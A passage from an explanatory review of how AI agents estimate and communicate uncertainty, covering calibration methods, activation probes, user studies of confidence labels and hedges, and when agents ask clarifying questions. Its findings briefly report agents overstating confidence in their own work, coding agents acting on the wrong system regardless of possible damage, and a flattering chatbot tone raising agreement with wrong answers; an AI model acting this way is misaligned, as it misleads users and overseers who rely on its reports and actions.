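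The forecasts in *rTaste* were better than a forecast based only on how often such results occurred. However, a model that read only the experiment's description and the original paper did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiment, even though the agent had done more reading and searching.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much better self-assessment in web research. They tested five open models, including Kimi K2.6, on questions with short, definite answers. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. But halfway through the run, no measure exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

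The researchers attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then jumped to 85% when it opened a page about Francis Bartels, the right answer. The earlier scores mostly reflected searches that the agent later abandoned.

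These results may differ from Kaddour's because the tasks differ. An agent that has found a person who fits every clue has strong evidence that its answer is right. In Kaddour's study, the agent reviewing a patch couldn't run the code, so it had to predict how the code would behave. If so, users should trust an agent's final confidence more when the agent could check its answer than when it could only reread its work.

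### Learning from the whole run

A developer can train a separate calibrator on past runs instead of asking the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which turns the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote into 48 features of the run. These features describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was.

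A logistic regression then combines the features:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

Each x is a feature, and training on runs marked as successes or failures sets the weights w and the constant b. This simple model needs relatively few marked runs, and a developer can see from its weights which features matter. A reduced version of HTC sets the less useful weights to zero. The table compares that version with the agent's stated confidence.

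| Test | ECE: stated → HTC | AUROC: stated → HTC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE almost disappeared while the ranking barely improved, so the calibrator had mainly learned to give lower scores.

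Calibration transferred poorly between some kinds of task. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on the similar questions of HotpotQA, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA itself. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC there was 0.645, as good as that of the calibrator trained on the exam, so it ranked runs by their chance of success equally well, even though its confidence values were inaccurate.

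An HTC calibrator trained on seven datasets was better calibrated on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, than one trained on GAIA itself, even though GAIA was not among the seven. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.118, compared with 0.142. But it was worse at separating successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686. HTC also needs token probabilities, which many leading models don't provide. The version tested needs the complete run, so it can be used to assess a result but not to warn the user during the run.

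### Probes on an agent's activations

A model's internal activations may contain information that its output probabilities do not. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests two ways to estimate from these activations whether an agent has succeeded. The first, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the activations move as the agent reasons, acts and reads the result, and summarises the movement in 28 features. The second, the Action Representation Probe, takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. Both methods then use logistic regression to turn these numbers into a probability of success.

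The researchers tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks, which makes nine combinations. Averaging their results over the nine gives these figures:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| HTC | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The action probe ranked runs better than HTC in eight of the nine combinations. Measuring how the activations moved did no better than HTC on average. Token probabilities had an excellent ECE but almost no ability to separate successes from failures, like Score A in the earlier payments example.

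Like other probes, the action probe is fast but requires access to the model's internals. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, no run was longer than 10 turns, and the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task. The results therefore don't show whether a probe would work on a run of several hundred actions, or on a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

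A high AUROC can also come from recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task its AUROC is 0.50, because they all get the same score.

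In the large collections of runs studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind a typical AUROC compare different tasks or different models. When the comparison included only repeated attempts by one model at one task, early predictions had an AUROC of 0.50–0.55, and probes on internal activations did little better than other methods. Predictions improved later in the run. In simulations, stopping runs early saved resources only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84–0.93.

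Mammen and colleagues ran each model only once on each task, so their results can't show how far the action probe detects failing runs rather than hard tasks. Li and colleagues partly checked for this problem and found that an agent's confidence predicted success better after its last change of direction, on both easy and hard questions.

### Choosing what people review

Reviewers can use a low score to decide which finished results to check first, whether it reflects a hard task or a bad run, because either makes the result more likely to be wrong. A team can also get a score before the run. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success from estimates of the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so a team could give the hardest tasks to a stronger model or to a person.

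How much the scores help a reviewer depends on their AUROC. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 30. Choosing at random would find 9 of the wrong ones on average. If the scores of right and wrong patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, reviewing the 30 lowest-scored patches would find about 11 at an AUROC of 0.58, which GPT-5.2-Codex achieved after its work. It would find about 17 at the action probe's 0.76 and 20 at the 0.85 of Li's research agents. Even at 0.85, about 10 wrong patches would go unreviewed.

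Accepting results automatically above a fixed score is riskier, because it depends on calibration as well as ranking. Across Kaddour's three models, accepting every patch with a score of 70% or more would have let through about 156 of the 216 failed patches (72%) after the ordinary review and about 97 (45%) after the bug-finding review.

Marked runs can correct the scale of such scores. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, marking 25 was usually enough to improve the calibration of the raw forecasts, but marking even 200 did not improve the ranking.

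A low final confidence score can also trigger a second attempt before a person sees the result. Li and colleagues found that restarting runs with low final confidence worked better than intervening partway through. Midway scores are too weak a signal to justify abandoning a run, but an agent may still have good reason to stop and ask the user about a particular action.

Whatever score a team uses, it can find out what the score misses only by reviewing some of the results it would otherwise accept.

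## What do people do when an AI says it is unsure?

A confidence score helps only if people respond to it well. A signal of doubt can lower someone's trust in an answer, lead them to check it, or improve their final decision, and any of these can happen without the others. A bookkeeper who reads that an invoice agent is 70% sure of a payment may feel uneasy but approve it anyway. Or they may check the invoice and miss a mistake, or cancel a correct payment. A study that measures only trust therefore can't show that a signal prevents errors.

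### Labels, percentages and sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and already used AI regularly.

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 947 people said they verify some chatbot answers but not all, 39 said they never do and 14 said they always do. In the survey on hallucinations mentioned earlier, 38% said "always", but Warren and colleagues asked about seven separate ways of checking, which probably made "always" a harder answer to give. One of the least common ways of checking was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, and 59% said the same of everyday questions such as recipes.

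In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants got a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. A control group saw no indicator. The other groups saw one of these:

- a label saying that confidence was high or low
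- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons, with confident or cautious wording in the answer

Participants then rated the answer on five-point scales. Those who saw a high-confidence indicator rated its accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. The difference was small, at about 0.16 standard deviations. Whether the answer was right made a difference of the same size (Cohen's d = 0.16, where d, like Hedges' g, is measured in standard deviations).

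The format mattered little. Participants trusted answers with labels more than those with percentages (d = 0.13), and the same was true of source icons (d = 0.16). Participants who saw sources with matching wording were more likely than those who saw the bubble to say they had enough information to judge the answer (d = 0.14). The topic had a larger effect, as participants trusted gardening answers more than medical ones (d = 0.25). The comparisons between formats average the high-confidence and low-confidence versions, so they show which format people liked but not which one helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Percentages may have scored lower simply because "30%" sounds worse than "low".

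The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94). This is not evidence against confidence indicators, because people normally have to decide before they know whether an answer is right, and they no longer need an indicator once they know. A more serious problem is that the effects were so small before participants were told. That may be partly because they were only giving opinions about a screenshot, with no decision to make and no sources to open. The experiment therefore measured trust but not checking or decisions.

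Trust fell by 0.57 points after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation the indicator set. But people who saw high confidence also tended to start with more trust, so their trust had more room to fall.

### What users think "confidence" means

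The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

One participant believed that high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If the invoice agent is well calibrated and gives 85% confidence to each of 100 payments, about 15 of them are likely to be wrong. A bookkeeper who takes the 85% to mean that the agent has already checked the payments, rather than as a probability, would expect no errors and have no reason to look for them.

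Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although participants in the experiment trusted percentages least. Many also wanted to see the sources behind the score, and one suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer.

### Hedges in words

An AI can also express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early experiment that measured trust, checking and decisions together. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and could also search the web. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

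First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, and their agreement with those answers from 80.9% to 74.8%. Participants who saw these hedges also got more answers right, 72.8% compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. General hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. People who had no AI at all got 74.2% right, so the hedges did little more than offset the mistakes caused by a very unreliable assistant.

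The evidence is mixed on whether hedges lead people to check an AI's answers. In the group whose AI hedged in the first person, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But use of sources did not differ significantly between the groups with and without hedges.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The table shows how often each group answered correctly when the AI's answer had no hedge and when it had one.

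| Wording | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. Whether a hedge helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held elsewhere, first-person hedges placed at random would improve decisions only for an AI that is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For one that is wrong 10% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points (0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0). The figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is rough, but a reliable AI needs hedges that appear more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

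Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each is probably based on only about 25 judgements. Even so, if a model uses "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" interchangeably, people could respond quite differently to the same level of doubt.

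How people check an answer may also affect their trust. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate users to verify an answer. They ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report that verification improved users' experience. People who checked by reading the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who checked its sources, but found the process smoother. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between trust and convenience. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, since an explanation may have exposed a real weakness in the answer. Self-reported trust and reliance don't measure whether people made better decisions.

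### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single score or hedge doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

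The red shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no sign that the extra agreement was mainly with right answers. The step-by-step diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking.

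None of the displays significantly changed the share of correct answers, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Some participants found the shaded words useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise". The study used a different method to estimate uncertainty for each display and did not calibrate the scores, so its results can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the estimates' quality.

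Highlighting had nearly the opposite effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered a question themselves, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. On logic questions from a law school admission test, highlighting uncertain words made people better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that difference could be due to chance. When people had to estimate a quantity, highlighting made them significantly less willing to adopt good advice in full.

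The experiment measured reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio can improve even when people follow right advice less often. If the rate for right advice falls from 80% to 60% and the rate for wrong advice falls from 60% to 40%, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5, but the share of right advice that people ignore doubles from 20% to 40%.

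On the logic questions, the only design that significantly improved the ratio was a plain disclaimer telling people to verify the information. The disclaimer was the same for every answer, so it did not show which advice was wrong. No design significantly changed people's overall accuracy. The researchers warn that a disclaimer may stop working once users have seen it many times.

Highlighting can also mislead people about the text that isn't highlighted. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked that text. This assumption is especially risky when a model makes a mistake consistently, because methods based on repeated samples leave such mistakes unmarked.

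### A friendly tone

People also respond to cues that contain no information about accuracy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One version of the chatbot was neutral, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

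When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers ran many tests, so it needs to be replicated.

With the warm tone, people agreed with more wrong answers, but the tone had no significant effect on checking or on the share of correct answers. That share did not have to fall because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

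Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. A signal of doubt may therefore make little difference to people who already check everything, while those who check nothing would have to break a strong habit to act on it.

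### Flags that appear too often

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 10 contain errors. A broad flag marks 40 outputs, including 8 of the 10 with errors, while a narrow flag marks 10 outputs, including 6 with errors. As in the earlier payments example, checking an output takes 15 minutes and finds half of the errors present, and each error found saves 200 minutes.

| | Broad flag | Narrow flag |
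|---|---|---|
| Outputs marked | 40 | 10 |
| Errors among them | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms | 32 | 4 |
| Chance that a marked output is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Errors among unmarked outputs | 2 of 60 | 4 of 90 |
| Time spent checking every marked output | 600 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Time saved by the errors found | 800 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Net saving | 200 minutes | 450 minutes |

The broad flag catches more errors than the narrow one but saves less than half as much time. If the 40 outputs it marks include all 10 that the narrow flag marks, the other 30 contain only two errors. Checking one of those 30 takes 15 minutes and saves about 7 on average. The broad flag is better only if finding an error saves more than 450 minutes, as it might when the error is a very large wrong payment.

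This calculation assumes that people check everything a flag marks. Four out of five outputs that the broad flag marks are correct, so users may start to skip checks, as they do with frequent approval prompts. They would have to check three quarters of the marked outputs to look at as many errors as the narrow flag marks. If they have time for only 10 checks, they will look at 2 errors on average with the broad flag and 6 with the narrow one.

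The narrow flag leaves four errors unmarked instead of two. Users who previously spotted some of these errors may stop looking if they take the absence of a flag as approval. An interface should therefore state what the flag does not cover.

### What a useful flag says

A flag should show where the doubt is, why it exists and what the user can do about it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared an interface that does all of this with ordinary confidence cues in *U-Lens*. They first watched 12 people mark doubtful passages in long AI-written texts. Some doubts were about a single word or date, but others were about how two statements fitted together. One participant noticed that a text gave 1054 as the year astronomers observed an object, but 1968 as the year they first detected it. Highlighting either date alone would not explain the problem.

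The resulting tool groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them, and gives each one an explanation and possible responses. Eighteen people checked text with the tool and with the confidence cues, with a limited budget for verification. They checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with the tool than with the cues. The study was small, and because it compared whole interfaces, it can't show how much the explanations or the suggested responses contributed.

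*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical AI's answer 2 points out of 5 for a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" and 3 for naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. For a full score, the answer must separate what is established from what is unresolved and, where relevant, identify a reasonable next step.

The bookkeeper would learn very little if the invoice agent reported only that it was "70% confident". A more useful flag would be: "Invoice 1042-R has the same supplier and amount as invoice 1042, which you paid on 3 June. It may be a corrected copy. Compare the two before paying." With links to both invoices, this flag would show that a check is needed and make it easier. The bookkeeper would also be more likely to find the error, because they would know what to compare. A simple program that compares suppliers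 and amounts could raise the same flag, even when the agent has high confidence that the copy is a new charge.

Few studies have tested such flags in agents that take actions. Most of the experiments above used questions with one right answer, and users could check the answer before it had any effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists numbers, categories such as "low confidence" and clarifying questions as possible signals of uncertainty, and calls for user studies of which ones lead to appropriate reliance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran some of the few experiments with a working agent, but they tested ways to review a finished run.

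*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 210 people who judged an AI's moves in a shared task involving a board. On average, they rated the likelihood that a move was correct at 67 out of 100 after messages that described the move, and at 56 after hedged messages. When they could see the board, the rating was 54, although they thought the AI sounded almost as confident as it did without hedges. Seeing the board lowered their ratings about as much as the hedge did. For an agent that sends payments, this suggests showing the bookkeeper the two invoices as well as saying that the agent is unsure.

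## When should an agent consult the user before acting?

Settling a doubtful point before the work starts often takes less effort than finding and undoing the mistake afterwards. An agent can ask the user a question, or write out a plan and wait for the user to accept it. An agent only asks about doubts it has noticed, and the invoice agent did not doubt that the corrected copies were new charges. A plan can reveal a decision the agent made without doubt, but the user has to read it and recognise that the decision is wrong.

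### The rule for asking

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a quarterly report. The agent takes 30 actions to build a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

Suppose an agent is unsure whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. A wrong guess would lose the user 60 minutes, and answering a question would take 5. If the agent gives calendar quarters a 70% chance and fiscal quarters 30%, guessing calendar quarters has an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. An answer would avoid that loss and take only 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chances are 95% and 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, which is less than the time a question takes, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

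In general, let pᵢ be the probability that the user meant i, and L(a, i) the loss if the agent does a when the user meant i. Without an answer, the agent does best by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. If an answer would remove the loss entirely, the agent should ask when

minₐ Σ pᵢ × L(a, i) > c

where c is the cost of interrupting. Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information. When there are two readings and either mistake costs the same, the agent should ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above c/L, which is 5/60 or about 8% for the report.

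The losses are often unequal. Suppose the invoice agent is 95% sure that a bill is a new charge. A double payment takes 200 minutes to fix, so paying has an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10 minutes. If holding back a genuine charge loses 20 minutes, holding the bill has an expected loss of 0.95 × 20 = 19 minutes. Paying is the better guess, but its expected loss is still more than the 5 minutes lost by asking, so the agent should ask. With the same 95% confidence, it should have gone ahead with the report, so no single confidence threshold is right for both tasks.

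Current agents seem to take little account of how much damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, varying the possible damage and how clearly each instruction stated what to do and which system to act on. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the target was unclear, while cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect.

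The probabilities in the rule must also reflect uncertainty about the request, not about how to carry it out. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) therefore separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's predictions.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same separation with a prompt. Before every action, the agent rates how unclear the request is. A score of 0 means only one solution is correct, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask the user. The prompt is easy to add to any model, but the score is not a probability and does not reflect how serious a mistake would be, so a designer would need a lower threshold for payments than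 for reports.

### What the rule leaves out

The 5 minutes in the example include the user's attention but not the agent's waiting time. If the user is away for two hours and the report is due in one, waiting may be worse than guessing. The agent can reduce the delay by first doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting the figures for each month.

The rule also treats each question separately. Suppose the agent has three questions, and each answer would save 3 minutes on average. If an interruption for one question takes 5 minutes, none is worth asking alone. But if the second and third questions add only a minute each, asking all three together takes 7 minutes and saves 9.

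The most serious gap is that the agent can only weigh interpretations it has thought of. The invoice agent never considered that a corrected copy might replace an earlier bill, so it estimated an expected loss of 0. Many agents are also overconfident about their own work, which likewise makes them underestimate the loss. An agent that sees a 5% chance of being wrong when the chance is really 30% will go ahead and lose 18 minutes on average, not the 3 it expects.

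### How quickly an answer loses its value

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer was worth 18 minutes at the start and 75% of the actions now depend on it, it is worth at most 4.5 minutes, so a 5-minute question no longer pays.

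To measure the decline, they took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with some information removed. They stopped the agent from asking questions and instead supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the run. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on tasks that use a range of software tools.

| Missing information | Given at 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given | Given from the start |
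|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it was gone by 30% of the way through the run. Information about data lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can work out some of it by exploring.

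The paper's results include an exception to the claim in its abstract that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. On programming tasks with a missing constraint, the success rate was 0.68 even when the agent learned the constraint 90% of the way through the run, compared with 0.56 when it never did. Some of these averages cover few combinations of task and model, so small differences may be noise.

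Models that could choose when to ask the user a question did not ask early. Each model was run in 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now several releases old.

### A guarantee from past cases

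The rule depends on probabilities that may be wrong. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using past cases to decide how much confidence is enough. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a robot that follows instructions in everyday language. The system, KnowNo, has to handle requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

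KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability, which serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

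The threshold comes from past cases for which people have marked the correct option. Suppose there are nine, and the model's confidence in the correct option was 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 35% and 10%. For N past cases and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the confidence in position k when they are ranked from highest to lowest, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With nine cases and an error rate of 20%, k is 8, so the threshold is 35%. If the invoice agent used this method and gave "new charge" 55% and "replaces an earlier bill" 40%, both options would remain, so it would ask the user. If it gave them 80% and 15%, it would treat the bill as a new charge without asking.

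If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the confidence in its correct option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It falls below the threshold only in the two lowest places, so the correct option remains at least 80% of the time. If other options remain too, a person picks the correct one, so the agent makes a mistake only when the correct option is missing, and its success rate is also at least 80%.

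This guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, but the agent then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still reached its target of 85% correct plans with this model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

Using the better model, a real robot in an office kitchen chose the right action 87% of the time with KnowNo and 62% of the time without any help. With KnowNo, it completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right action. A simpler method, which added options until their total confidence reached a set level, chose equally well but asked for help in 81% of cases.

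### What the guarantee does not cover

The threshold's guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, so it no longer holds if the company takes on suppliers who bill in an unfamiliar way. The person's answers must also be right. For example, a bookkeeper who mistakes a corrected copy for a new charge will choose the wrong option.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. The six corrected copies made up 10% of the 60 invoices, so an agent with a 15% error allowance could get all six wrong and still meet its target. KnowNo counts every error equally, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a rotten apple in the wrong bin. It limits how often the robot is wrong, whereas the rule for asking compares the expected loss with the burden of a question.

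In long tasks, each action changes what the agent sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole run as one case and recorded the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. A threshold based on these lowest values covers the entire run.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The target was to plan correctly in 75% of trials, and the robot did so in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. In a run of hundreds of steps, the lowest confidence would usually be even lower. That would reduce the threshold and keep more options, so the agent could end up asking at nearly every step.

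A successor, *LBAP* (2024), also accounts for whether each action is feasible, to match the robot's confidence more closely to its chance of success. Software agents face more open-ended choices than a robot at a kitchen counter. It is hard to reduce a vague programming request to four options, or to collect hundreds of similar requests with known answers. Methods such as the prompt with a fixed threshold are easier to use on these requests, but they offer no guarantee.

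### Do coding agents notice missing information?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents ask the user questions when they should. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full description and answered only from that, or said that it didn't have the information.

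In one experiment, agents received either the full or the shortened description and could choose whether to ask questions. Some prompts merely permitted questions, while others encouraged them. The table shows how often each model asked when told that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the description was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
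| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models clearly distinguished incomplete descriptions from complete ones. Llama asked questions almost every time, so the user couldn't tell from them whether a request was unclear. The prompt's wording had a large effect. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the incomplete descriptions instead of 82%.

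These gaps were probably easier to notice than many real ones, because the shortened descriptions had lost most of their code and error messages. Unclear reports from real users more often include those details. A missing requirement is harder for the agent to notice when the user has given plenty of technical detail.

The models in that study are old, but *CONTRA* (2026) reports that newer agents still often miss necessary questions when the model alone decides whether to ask. Its method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

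### Do agents ask the right questions?

A question is useful if the answer affects the result and the user knows it but the agent can't find it out alone. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Another asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and got to the sorting order only in its third turn. A third model asked nothing and sorted the list by ID.

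In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six but obtained only slightly more information, partly because it asked for details it could have found in the code. Deepseek's questions were often so technical that a real user might not have known the answers. Llama asked questions that were too vague, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds".

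Asking the user helps only if the agent can use the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from the simulated user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer and then searched for them anyway.

### Do agents that ask finish more tasks?

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every agent to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the problems with shortened descriptions than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Deepseek reached 59% and Llama 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 also took longer when it asked, averaging 75 steps instead of 65.

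These results may understate the benefit of asking, because Qwen sometimes filled gaps from its own knowledge of the projects. A model that has seen a public problem in training may solve it without information that it would have to ask for on a private codebase.

*Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, divides the work between two agents. One reads the record of the run and looks for missing information, while the other explores and edits the code. The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives the results in more detail. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened SWE-bench Verified problems, they were:

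| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Shortened description, no questions | 54.8% |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Two agents, one looking for gaps | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% |

The pair of agents recovered nearly all of the success lost to the missing details. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, averaging three questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the rest, while an agent that could not ask solved 77.6% of them, so staying silent did no harm. The figures imply that success on the problems it did ask about rose from about 44% to 66%. Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the problems with this arrangement, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged nearly nine each time, a burden on the user that the success rate doesn't measure.

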